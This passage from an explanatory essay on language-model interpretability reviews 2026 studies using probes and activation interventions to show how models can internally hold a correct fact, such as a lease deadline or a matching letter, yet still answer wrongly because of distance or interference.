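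A probe can also be right where the model is wrong even if no information was lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to the lease. Suppose a model always gives "thirty" a probability of 0.6, but gives "ninety" 0.3 when ninety is correct and 0.1 when it isn't. The model answers "thirty" every time. A probe could correct all its errors, but so could anyone who looked at the output probabilities. The fact influenced the output, but not enough to change the answer.

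The text of an answer can also be as informative as the model's internal vectors. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a predictor using ten features of the visible answers matched or beat the probes. To show that a model's internal vectors contain information missing from its output, a researcher would have to compare the probe with such predictors, which Lu and colleagues did not do.

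Newer studies combine probes with interventions. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models inputs such as "KEY1 = [apple]", followed by filler, "KEY2 = [banana]" and more filler, then asked for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong word after gaps of 256 tokens, a probe of the last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. At 512 tokens, it did so 39% of the time. The right word was therefore often recoverable even when the model answered incorrectly, but the decline with distance suggests that some of the information was missing.

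Karim and colleagues also copied internal vectors from runs with correct answers into runs with wrong ones. Copying the output of late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feedforward networks tended to push the model towards the wrong one. With gaps of 1,024 tokens, repeating the correct pair every 128 tokens near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Repetition shortens the distance, adds copies that attract attention and makes the fact easier to use, so it would help under any of the three explanations.

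The clearest evidence that a model can attend to the right text and still answer wrongly comes from a memory task. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) showed 15 models sequences of 24 letters and asked whether each letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. The models often wrongly reported a match when the matching letter was one place too near or too far.

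When a model missed a true match, its most important heads had still attended to the right place in 84% to 93% of cases. In false alarms, they usually attended to the misleading letter, as heads that search for a matching letter would. Yet a probe could distinguish true matches from misleading ones almost perfectly when the letter to compare was two or three places back, while the models' answers barely distinguished them.

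Gong then tested two remedies. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads hardly improved performance. Weakening the information about the letters in the other places, while leaving the correct one unchanged, improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and distance. The median gain was about twelve times the gain from sharpening. Weakening the same amount of random information had no effect.

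In this task, other letters interfered with the answer even when the main heads attended to the right one. Competition and misplaced attention are therefore separate questions. A superseded draft could mislead a model because its thirty-day figure mixes with the valid ninety-day figure in later layers. Deleting the draft would then help even though the attention weights had looked correct. However, Gong's sequences are far shorter than the lease, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters.

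Gong's intervention shows that the other letters do harm, but it doesn't test whether the models use the location that the probe decodes. A researcher could test this on the lease by changing the part of the internal vector that a probe decodes as "page 40" until the probe decodes it as the annex with the draft. If the model's answer then switched from 2 October to 1 December, the model would be using that information; otherwise, its answer didn't depend on what the probe decoded.
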